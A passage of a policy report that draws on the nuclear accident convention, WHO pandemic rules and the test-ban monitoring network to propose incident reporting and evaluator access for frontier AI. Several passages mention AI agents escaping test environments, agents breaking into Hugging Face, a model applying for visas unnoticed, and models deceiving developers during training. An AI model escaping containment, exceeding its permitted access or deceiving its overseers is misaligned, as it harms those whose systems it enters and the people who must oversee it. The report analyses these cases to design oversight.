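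The Netherlands preferred a rule that a government should notify other states of any accident serious enough to set off an extensive emergency response outside the plant. Under that rule, the Soviet Union would have had to give notice by the time it began to evacuate Pripyat, about 31 hours before the television statement. The weakness is that a government might delay an evacuation to avoid telling its neighbours, though this would risk its own people's lives.

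A similar rule could work for AI. If developers had to report any incident that made them take a system offline, OpenAI would have had to report on 5 July, six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would produce some trivial reports, but nobody would have to predict which escapes would matter.

### Provisional application

Article 13 allowed a state to declare that it would apply the convention provisionally until it entered into force for that state. Twelve states did so when they signed: Bulgaria, Byelorussia, China, East Germany, West Germany, Greece, North Korea, the Netherlands, Poland, Ukraine, the Soviet Union and Britain. (Byelorussia and Ukraine were Soviet republics with their own seats at the IAEA.) These declarations did much to fill the gap left by the first three parties, because they brought in several countries with large nuclear industries, including the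 Soviet Union, where the accident had just happened.

The states made different commitments. Ukraine and Byelorussia accepted "the obligations" of the convention from the day they signed. Britain would apply it only as far as its existing laws and administrative arrangements allowed, and Greece set a similar limit. Poland excluded the clause on disputes. In the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986), dated 2 October, Blix offered to have the agency carry out its functions provisionally too.

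The legal effect of these declarations is uncertain, although provisional application is normally binding. The agency advised the United Nations that a declaration had only the effect of "de facto application". It may have meant only that such declarations did not count towards the three acceptances the treaty needed. But the phrase could also mean that states were following the rules in practice without a legal duty to do so. Nobody had to settle the question, because no major accident tested it. Article 13 also sets no notice period for a state that wants to stop applying the treaty provisionally, whereas a full party must give a year's notice before it leaves.

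Some governments applied the convention only provisionally for years, despite the urgency of 1986. According to the IAEA list of September 1993, the convention took full effect for the Soviet Union in January 1987, for Britain in March 1990 and for the Netherlands in October 1991, while North Korea had still not ratified. Algeria, which made its declaration in 1987, ratified only in January 2004, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows. Provisional application brought these states in quickly, but it also reduced the pressure on them to ratify.

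### Did the guidelines fail?

The Soviet Union had helped write the voluntary guidelines, but in April 1986 it had exactly the kind of accident they described and told nobody. The guidelines did fail to produce a warning, but they were only a model for promises to warn, which most governments had not yet made. Their real failure came in the 15 months before the accident, when too few neighbouring countries used them to make such promises.

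The other reading is that the voluntary guidelines made a fast treaty possible. The wording and the timing both support this. Four weeks is very little time for 62 states to negotiate a treaty from scratch, and the experts could spend much of it discussing nuclear weapons because they already had a usable list of what a government should report.

Good drafting would not have produced a convention without the accident. The United States told the experts that it had proposed something similar in 1981 and that governments had not been ready until the last few months. In the same IAEA record, Austria's expert said it had taken considerable political will to turn the guidelines into draft conventions, but still called the compromise somewhat disappointing.

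The second reading is better, but it also shows a risk in drafting voluntary rules on AI incidents now. Negotiators in a hurry reuse the text they have, including its faults. After Chernobyl, they kept a vague phrase from the 1985 guidelines and dropped the practical test that made it usable. If the Paris Call's signatories agree on how to classify incidents, their definition may end up in a treaty after the first disaster, when nobody has time to improve it.

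### The convention since 1986

The convention had 68 parties by September 1993, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The IAEA has built the working arrangements that the treaty lacked. Its *Operations manual for incident and emergency communication* explains how governments and the agency exchange information in nuclear and radiological emergencies, according to PreventionWeb.

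The convention's biggest test was the Fukushima accident. Japan informed the IAEA of trouble at the plant on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami, which was much faster than the Soviet Union had reported Chernobyl. The information that followed was less satisfactory, and Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo. The agency later acknowledged that communication with Japan's official contact point had been difficult early on, and that it improved after his visit and the posting of liaison officers in Tokyo. The 1985 guidelines had suggested exchanging liaison staff, but the convention left this out.

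In April 2011 the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan held that the release would do no significant harm beyond its borders. If that was right, the convention probably did not require Japan to notify even a neighbour that wanted to judge the risk for itself.

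In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and many suspected the Mayak nuclear complex there. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has reported an accident that would explain the release. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a government that knew where the ruthenium came from could have argued it had no duty to report the release.

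## Disease outbreaks: early voluntary compliance and the sharing of virus samples

The nuclear convention left each government to judge whether an accident was worth reporting. Two decades later, health officials wrote a practical test for deciding which health events to report into the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country. The regulations did not take effect until June 2007, but H5N1 bird flu was already spreading through parts of Asia, Europe and Africa, so in May 2006 governments agreed to follow the influenza rules voluntarily before then.

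### What the 2005 regulations require

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted the revised International Health Regulations on 23 May 2005. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) explains why the previous version had stopped working. That version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could use only information from governments, which often did not report outbreaks because they feared the political and economic consequences.

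Under the new rules, a government has 48 hours to assess an unusual health event. If the event may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the government has another 24 hours to notify WHO. It also has 24 hours to respond when WHO asks about an outbreak reported by another source. Each country names a national focal point, an office that handles these messages, and WHO keeps its own contact points available at all times.

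Officials use a flow chart to decide what to report. They report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype to WHO without further assessment. For anything else, they work through questions about how serious the event is and how likely it is to spread abroad. British researchers tried a draft of the chart on 30 events from the 2003 surveillance bulletin for England and Wales, and it flagged 12, including every event they considered a potential international emergency. The US–China channel for AI incidents could use something similar, with a short list of events that always require a call (an agent leaving its test environment, for example) and a few questions for the rest.

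WHO can now also use information from journalists, doctors and private organizations, so a government gains less by staying silent. These sources do not help if nobody has noticed the outbreak. Countries had until 2012 to build the capacity to detect and assess outbreaks, with possible extensions to 2016. Baker and Fidler expected weak local services to limit the system more than weak national ones.

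### Following the rules a year early

The regulations could take effect without waiting for parliaments, because they bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time. Their text set the starting date at two years after WHO formally notified its members of their adoption. In May 2006, when that date was still a year away, H5N1 had killed 124 people in ten countries, according to Reuters' *Countries opt to speed up bird flu reporting rules* (2006), and experts feared that it might begin to pass easily between humans.

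The World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA59.2 on 26 May 2006. Its French text, *Application du Règlement sanitaire international (2005)*, lists the provisions that states should apply at once, including those on notification, focal points, verification and the treatment of travellers. States were to name a focal point within 90 days, report every probable or confirmed human case of bird flu, and keep to the regulations' time limits. The Assembly also urged them to send virus samples to WHO's partner laboratories promptly and regularly.

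A government could do all this without prejudice to its position on the regulations, so even one that planned to object to them later could take part. A temporary task force would advise WHO until the regulations took effect and a permanent roster of experts could replace it. WHO's acting head, Anders Nordström, called the decision "more of a political commitment" (CIDRAP News, *WHO invokes flu rules a year early*, 2006).

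WHO staff described the commitment inconsistently. The WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2006) told African governments that early compliance meant using the flow chart for any event that might be an international emergency, although the resolution covered only influenza.

Evidence that states complied early is thin. In March 2007 the WHO Secretariat reported to the Assembly that more than half of the member states had named a focal point, although the 90-day period for doing so had ended the previous August. This is a poor result because naming an office is one of the easiest steps on the list, though some health ministries may have been short of staff rather than unwilling. The Secretariat gave no figures on how fast governments had reported cases.

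Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, come closest to measuring how quickly outbreaks were reported. They matched 322 outbreak reports from 2003 to mid-2009 on WHO's website with reports of the same events on ProMED-mail, a private alert service that needs no official clearance. The ProMED reports appeared about four days earlier on average, and the gap shrank over the period. The researchers attribute this to the 2005 regulations, but they also report that the gap fell sharply in 2003 and 2004, right after SARS and before the Assembly adopted the regulations. They also do not separate the voluntary year from the years around it.

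Tsai and colleagues warn that a shrinking gap does not show that governments are reporting sooner after an outbreak begins. The gap was longest in countries with the most civil liberties, probably because a free press reports outbreaks before officials do. Where officials can suppress the news, both services may learn of an outbreak late and at the same time.

The early start did let WHO practise its legal and operational procedures before a pandemic required them. The task force went through them when it first met in September 2006. It also proposed working out the best ways to share influenza viruses and genetic sequences quickly. Within a few months, a country with one of the worst outbreaks had stopped sharing them.

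### A network that ran on custom

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent viruses. Since 1952 a network of laboratories under WHO has collected them. National laboratories send samples to a few specialist centres, which analyse them, watch for dangerous changes and prepare viruses suitable for vaccines. Companies receive these viruses and use them to make the vaccine.

For half a century the arrangement depended mostly on habit. *Navigating the policy landscape* describes a system of open sharing without comprehensive rules or supervision. The laboratories had terms of reference, but nobody had clearly defined what a country could expect in return for supplying a virus, or what a company could do with that virus.

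Sharing virus samples by custom worked while the samples led mainly to seasonal vaccines and few people thought about who owned a virus. H5N1 made samples much more valuable. If a pandemic began, the countries that had supplied the virus would probably be among the last to get the vaccine.

### Indonesia stops sending viruses

Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with WHO in late 2006. Fidler's *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008) traces the decision to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO then acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. The virologist Malik Peiris, interviewed in *One world, one health*, says that the vaccine was too expensive for Indonesia and that its government was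 understandably upset.

Other developing countries supported the complaint. Indonesia also relied on the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognizes states' rights over the biological resources in their territory. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* calls this the first explicit use of that convention in a dispute over human pathogens.

Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples lasted for most of 2007. During that time, scientists trying to tell whether the virus was becoming more contagious lost access to samples from a country it had hit hard. Indonesia resumed some sharing in the second week of September, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* described the underlying dispute as unresolved.

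The United States argued that withholding viruses was illegal as well as dangerous. In *U.S. Statement on Pandemic-Influenza Preparedness*, Agwunobi (2007), its assistant secretary for health, told the Assembly on 23 May that withholding them "will violate" duties under the regulations, which were due to take effect three weeks later. Even after that date his argument was doubtful, because the regulations require governments to send public health information but do not expressly require them to hand over samples. The voluntary resolution of 2006 did mention biological material, so on this point it covered more than the binding regulations. Indonesia disregarded the resolution without any legal consequence.

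### Four years of interim measures

The Assembly first responded in May 2007 with a resolution that linked virus sharing to benefits for the countries that share. Shashikant's *WHA avian flu decision links sharing of virus and benefits* reports that the resolution took more than a week of hard negotiation. Member states were to continue sending samples while a working group and then an intergovernmental meeting looked for permanent terms. The resolution also called for an expert report on patents.

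In 2008 WHO added an electronic tracking system that let governments see which laboratories and companies had received their viruses. This addressed one of the complaints countries had made, that others were using their viruses without their knowledge, but it did not make vaccines cheaper. An AI developer could similarly keep a log of the access requests it grants and refuses, and let evaluators see it.

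WHO told the Assembly in 2010 that negotiators had agreed on most of a new framework by May 2009, but not on the standard contract for giving viruses to companies. That contract would determine who paid for what. While they argued, a different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic. WHO distributed vaccine and antiviral drugs to poorer countries, although Peiris concedes there was not enough for everybody. It relied on donations because it had no contracts entitling it to supplies.

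### How the 2011 framework binds companies

The World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011, as a resolution that does not bind governments. Governments are expected to share influenza viruses with pandemic potential quickly, and much of the rest is worded just as softly. For instance, governments "should urge" vaccine makers to set aside part of their output for developing countries (reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, 2022).

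The binding terms are in two standard material transfer agreements. The first covers transfers between laboratories inside the network, which should not seek patents on the material. The second, SMTA 2, is a contract between WHO and anyone outside the network who wants the viruses, such as a vaccine company, and no government has to ratify it.

A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate a share of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve a share for WHO at an affordable price. Other options cover antiviral drugs and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. The company may pass the material on only to others that have signed a contract with WHO. In 2019 the Assembly extended the requirement to some companies that use the material indirectly.

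By the early 2020s WHO had signed these contracts with more than a dozen vaccine and drug makers. Together the contracts are supposed to give WHO real-time access to about 10 per cent of global pandemic vaccine production, according to its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Real-time access matters because a promise to deliver after rich countries had filled their own orders would have repeated the problem. The parties also review each contract at least every four years so that it still fits the company when a pandemic comes, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.

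Companies that use the network also pay. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* put their joint contribution at $28 million a year in 2020, about half of what the network cost to run when governments negotiated the deal. The payment is set out in the framework rather than in the contracts, so WHO has fewer ways to enforce it.

The contracts have two weaknesses. A company can now build a vaccine virus from a published genetic sequence, without receiving a sample, and the framework's definition of biological material does not include sequence data. The contracts also bind a manufacturer but not the government of the country where its factory is. That government could ban exports in a pandemic, and WHO would then not receive the vaccine despite having a valid contract. Nobody knows how serious this is, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

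### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The dispute over influenza recurred on a much larger scale with Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020 without asking for anything in return, and companies developed vaccines very quickly. Rich countries then bought several times as many doses as their populations needed. The influenza framework did not apply because Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus.

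The Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It does not bind anyone yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding, because governments cannot sign it until the Assembly has adopted an annex. They left the hardest part, a system for pathogen access and benefit sharing, to that annex.

| Point | Influenza framework of 2011 | Pandemic Agreement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form for states | Non-binding resolution, in use | Treaty, not yet open for signature |
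| What states share | Influenza viruses with pandemic potential | Pathogens with pandemic potential and their genetic sequence data |
| Form for companies | Contract with WHO | Contract with WHO, terms unsettled |
| Vaccine for WHO in a pandemic | About 10 per cent of production | A target of 20 per cent, at least half of it donated |

The figures for the new agreement come from Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Canadian report hostile to the treaty but clear about its terms. Governments missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year.

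An eighth round of talks in September 2026 produced little. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute says that lower-income countries want "ironclad guarantees" of drugs and vaccines in return for what they share. Some of them want a closed database whose users must register and sign contracts with WHO. Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have fast and easy access. Both sides have a point about Covid-19, because open data sped up vaccine development but did nothing to make distribution fair.

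Negotiators had not settled what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, or whether to leave out influenza because it already has a system. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November the African Group called for discussion of a model in which countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*, a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub and another with WHO.

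The ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November without an agreed text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the target. Until then, the influenza framework is the only global system of this kind in operation, and sharing samples in an outbreak of any other disease would again depend on goodwill. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, says it left WHO in January 2026.

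### Does sharing need a return?

Indonesia shared virus samples under an informal exchange until it concluded that others were getting all the benefit. AI developers also benefit from working with evaluators, including through free expert testing and a better reputation. A developer that stops finding evaluations useful, or finds that a critical report harms it more than refusing access would, has a reason to cut access.

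But Indonesia was the weaker party, asking for a fair share of vaccines it could not make. A developer makes and owns its model and keeps the profit, so it has no comparable claim to compensation for letting evaluators check the model's safety. Offering developers more in return for access might also give evaluators another reason to soften their reports.

The lesson fits incident reports better. A company that reports a near miss helps competitors that may not report their own. Developers would have more reason to report if they could see others' reports only by contributing their own.

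Withholding samples also gave Indonesia influence, because others could not easily replace them. Peter Horby, another scientist interviewed in *One world, one health*, thinks Indonesia's objection did some good because it forced people to consider how to share the benefits of research. A country can lose this kind of influence quickly. In 2016, Brazil's laws held up access to samples of the Zika virus, but once the virus reached Puerto Rico, American researchers got their samples there and the negotiations no longer mattered.

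Evaluators' position is more like Brazil's. If the best technical evaluators jointly refused to work without minimum terms, a company could still meet the Accord's audit clause by hiring an accounting firm. A developer has much more control over access, because nobody can obtain a closed model from anyone else.

### Can contracts do the work of a treaty?

The influenza contracts give companies enforceable duties under a system that binds no state. AI evaluators also have contracts, such as the ones OpenAI announced in November, but the developer largely decides the terms. WHO could set conditions because its laboratories had the viruses and the companies wanted them. It also offered every manufacturer the same published list of commitments, which made it harder for one company to bargain for an easier deal.

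To copy this, a government would need to control something that developers want, most obviously public contracts. Without a treaty, a group of governments could agree to buy frontier models only from developers that sign a standard contract on evaluator access, with minimum testing time, a right to publish and a duty to report incidents. Developers with large government sales would probably sign. Those that sell mainly to consumers could decline, much as a vaccine company might work from a published sequence to avoid the contract that comes with virus samples.

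It also matters who contracts with the company. WHO takes vaccine companies' money for the network but does not depend on them for future work, whereas private evaluators depend on developers for theirs. A public institute could therefore press a claim against a developer more easily than a private evaluator could, and it could still let private evaluators do the testing.

Even a good contract with a company would not stop a government from blocking access, whether by an export ban on vaccines or by an order like the American directive of June 2026. The governments that host the main developers would themselves have to promise not to interfere.

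## The nuclear test ban: shared monitoring without a treaty in force

WHO's influenza network depends on governments to send it virus samples, and Indonesia was able to stop sending them. A nuclear explosion is harder for a government to hide, because it shakes the ground in other countries. Since the 1990s, governments have built a worldwide network to detect such explosions and verify compliance with a treaty that has still not taken effect.

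### Why the treaty is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). India was the main objector. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough to adopt it, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

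The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the last stage of the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The drafters wanted the ban to cover every country able to build a bomb, but they also gave each of the 44 a veto over its entry into force. The 1986 nuclear accident convention needed only three states to enter into force.

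By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to a fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026), the body that runs the monitoring. The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

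The most recent of the 44 to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. Small states are still joining, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists Tonga as the 179th, but their ratifications do not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. Supporters hold a conference every two years to speed up its entry into force, but the conference cannot waive the requirement that all 44 ratify. In its September 2025 declaration, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, the conference regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states whose ratification is required.

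### The Preparatory Commission

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission by resolution on 19 November 1996, and its secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. The Commission's authority comes from that resolution. The treaty has no clause on provisional application, and no state applies it provisionally under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. The Commission is usually called the CTBTO, although the permanent organization of that name will exist only once the treaty is in force.

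Under the resolution, the Commission must prepare for the treaty's entry into force. The treaty requires the monitoring to work from the first day, so the Commission has to build the stations, run them and check the results beforehand. On these grounds, it has operated the network "provisionally" for more than 25 years.

CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the budget at about $139 million for each of 2025 and 2026, counting one euro as one dollar. Signatories pay assessed shares whether or not they have ratified. By the end of 2025 they had paid about 84 per cent of what they owed for the year, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. The Commission held its 2026 budget flat partly because its members let it keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus.

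The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 of the 337 facilities. It had certified 300 by 2019, so it added only seven in six years. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* attributes the difficulty of the remaining sites to logistics and politics. The older stations are also wearing out, and in 2025 the Commission worked on 62 projects to replace major equipment.

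The 89 host countries operate the stations. Fifty have signed an agreement or arrangement with the Commission on matters such as maintenance and customs duties, and 42 of these are in force. In countries without one in force, spare parts can get stuck in customs. Hosts also have to pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations planned under the treaty. Some poorer countries cannot afford this, so the European Union and a few governments help them.

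### How the data reach governments

The stations use four methods. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record waves in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases. The first three methods can detect and locate an explosion, but they cannot always show whether it was nuclear or chemical. Any radioactive traces that escape can show that it was nuclear.

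Each station sends its readings to a data centre in Vienna by satellite, mobile network or cable. Software makes a preliminary list of events, and analysts review it. The centre passes both raw and analysed data to the signatories, an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. After a suspected nuclear explosion, the signatories get its time, place, depth and magnitude within hours. The Commission leaves it to them to judge whether the event was a nuclear explosion.

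Governments that receive raw data can check the Commission's analysis, unlike readers of METR's redacted reports on OpenAI, who cannot check METR's. Some governments lack the staff or computers to use the data, so since 2022 the Commission has helped 17 states set up or revive national centres. By the end of 2025, 22 signatories also had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings.

Formally, the current monitoring is preparation for when the treaty enters into force. CTBTO (2025) describes the data as meant for states that are parties to the treaty to use in verifying compliance after that point. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty, but they already host stations and receive the data.

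### What the network has detected

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the network was far from complete, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. After the 2009 test, stations found no radioactive trace. The test of February 2013 was recorded by 94 seismic stations, and xenon from it was detected in Japan 55 days later. The seismic evidence was fast and reliable, but proof that an explosion was nuclear came weeks later or not at all. The late or missing proof mattered little in these cases because North Korea announced its tests.

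On 6 February 2026, the Commission's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, put the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes, or 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). In October 2025 he had said, less carefully, that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025).

### Inspections that nobody can request

The treaty provides for on-site inspections when an explosion is too small or too ambiguous to identify from a distance. A state that suspects a test could request an inspection, which would need at least 30 votes from the 51-state Executive Council. Because the treaty is not in force, the Council does not exist, and the Commission can share data from its stations but cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site.

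The Commission still trains for the task. In 2025 it had 96 people in training and another 140 on its roster, who practise on caves and old mines. Sri Lanka withdrew as host of the next full exercise, the first since 2014, and the Commission moved it to Namibia and rescheduled it for 2026.

A US accusation against China shows that the monitoring network's data cannot always establish whether a small seismic event was a nuclear test. On 6 February 2026, a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the explosion had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's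 *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In a second statement that day, Floyd confirmed that there had been two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). He said they were far below the network's limit for detecting nuclear tests and that their cause could not be determined from this data alone.

The two statements do not contradict each other, but the first sounded like a denial and the second left the question open. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) says the station that recorded the events is in Kazakhstan and reports that China denied any test. Inspectors might have settled the matter in 2020 by looking for radioactive gases such as argon-37. Half of any argon-37 decays in about 35 days, so the best evidence would have gone by the time Washington made its accusation in public, more than five years later. A right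 to inspect would have been useful only if the United States had raised the matter within months.

### The Russian stations that went quiet

On 8 August 2019 a weapon exploded at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, and killed five employees of the state nuclear company. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that American analysts thought the weapon was a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, and that a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this.

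Two days later the two closest radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. The South China Morning Post noted that they went offline just before particles from the blast were likely to reach them. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still transmitting. Russian officials told the Commission that the stations had "communication and network issues".

The physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other (Pollack, *Guest Post*, 2019). His calculation does not rule out a single fault in a network they shared, but the timing of such a fault would have been very convenient. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country’s August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that Russia's Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. The ministry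 may have wanted to avoid alarm at home, or to keep foreign experts from working out the engine's design from the mix of radioactive substances.

On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country". The Moscow Times (2019) also reported him as saying that the accident was none of the Commission's business. He was probably right about the law, because the treaty's duty to transmit data had not taken effect, even for states that had ratified it, as Russia had at the time. A signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, but a few days' silence about an accident that was not a nuclear test hardly does that.

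The convention on early notification, a treaty in force, was no more effective. When the IAEA asked about the accident, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. That is doubtful, since the convention covers any nuclear reactor wherever it is located.

Two of the stations were back by 20 August and began sending the readings they had stored. Lassina Zerbo, then the Commission's head, praised Moscow for its "excellent cooperation", according to the Stimson Center. This was generous, but he needed Russia to keep its stations running and could not compel it to. Because the stations normally report all day, the Commission's members could at least see at once which ones had stopped and when.

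### Testing moratoria

Apart from the treaty, the nuclear powers have said they will not test. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea promised in 2018 to suspend its tests. By June 2022, Floyd was asking it to renew that promise because of reports that it might resume testing, according to CTBTO (2022).

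A moratorium is easy to declare because the government doesn't have to give notice before a test, allow inspections or define what counts as a test. The US State Department has expressed concern about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, although both countries say they observe a moratorium. The declaration of September 2025 called on states to keep their moratoria but added that these lack the treaty's "permanent and legally binding effect".

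Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that the United States had never ratified, but it remained a signatory. In 2025 the Commission trained Russian station operators in Dubna, where one of the stations that stopped sending data in 2019 is located, and worked on new equipment for three other stations in Russia. The withdrawal was therefore mostly a political signal, and Russia stayed in the monitoring system, which operates without the treaty in force.

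On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Defense Department to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found it hard to say what he meant, because the Energy Department tests warheads and the military tests the missiles that carry them. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, interviewed specialists who expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. This is a strong argument against resuming tests for the United States, which has already held more than 1,000.

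Ryabkov replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. In February 2026 China called on the United States to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium. In April Floyd proposed that China, Russia and the United States find a way to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This would address Russia's stated complaint, though six other states would still have to ratify before the treaty could enter into force.

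The United States set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, said the purpose was to get better at detecting small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* adds that engineers placed the charge in a big cavity about 300 metres down. A cavity muffles the shock waves, so a government could use one to hide a test that the network would otherwise detect. By late October the US government had not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

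### Did the interim system help the treaty or replace it?

The Commission credits the treaty with a "firm and virtually unchallenged" norm against testing. Governments conducted more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996. They have tested on ten occasions since, and only North Korea has tested this century.

Monitoring probably protected a restraint on testing that began for other reasons. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before the Commission existed, and it certified its first stations only in 2000. Monitoring also did not deter North Korea, which tested knowing that the network would detect it. A government that can see for itself that its rivals are not holding large tests has less reason to resume its own. The protection is weakest for very small explosions, which were the subject of the American accusation in 2026.

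Arguably, though, the Commission made it too easy for states not to ratify. A state that signs but does not ratify gets the data, the tsunami warnings and a say over the budget without having to accept inspections on its own territory. The stalled ratifications are consistent with this argument, but most of the refusals came before the Commission had much to offer. India rejected the text in 1996. When the US Senate voted in 1999, the monitoring network barely existed, and many of the senators who voted no doubted that anyone could verify the ban. If the Commission had restricted its data to states that ratified, it might have lost the American and Chinese stations and the funding of the United States, its largest contributor.

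So the provisional system probably did little to delay ratification, and the world would know much less about nuclear tests without it. The rule of 44 did more harm. If fewer ratifications had been enough, Russia would have been a full party from the early 2000s, with a legal duty to transmit data in August 2019. To leave in 2023, it would have had to give six months' notice and name the "extraordinary events" that justified its departure. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) quotes these terms from the treaty. China and the United States would still not have been parties, which the drafters feared, but they are not parties under the existing rule either.

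### What the AI case lacks

The test ban can be monitored without inspectors for most purposes because other countries can detect any nuclear explosion large enough to be worth hiding. If Russia switched off its own monitoring stations, stations in Kazakhstan and Norway could still record the seismic waves from a Russian test.

AI has no such signal. A model that learns to deceive its developer during training, or an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage, leaves nothing for a foreign instrument to record. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what a model is doing inside it. The nearest equivalent is the victim's own records, through which Hugging Face discovered an incident in July 2026. These records help only when there is a victim who notices the incident. The State Department, for example, did not notice that an Anthropic model was applying for visas.

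An AI agreement that followed the test ban's order, with shared monitoring first and inspection later, would therefore have little to monitor. Evaluators need access from the start because there is no outside network to rely on in the meantime. Even the visits that OpenAI and Anthropic now allow give more access than the Commission can get at a suspected test site.

Developers could imitate the network's continuous reporting. A developer could regularly send an outside body a record showing that its monitoring was running and its logs were intact, without revealing the logs' contents. If the record stopped, as the Russian data did, others would know when to start asking questions. The developer would still control the instruments, as the Russian Defence Ministry did, and could falsify their data.

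## Voluntary codes with law behind them: the EU code of practice and US state statutes

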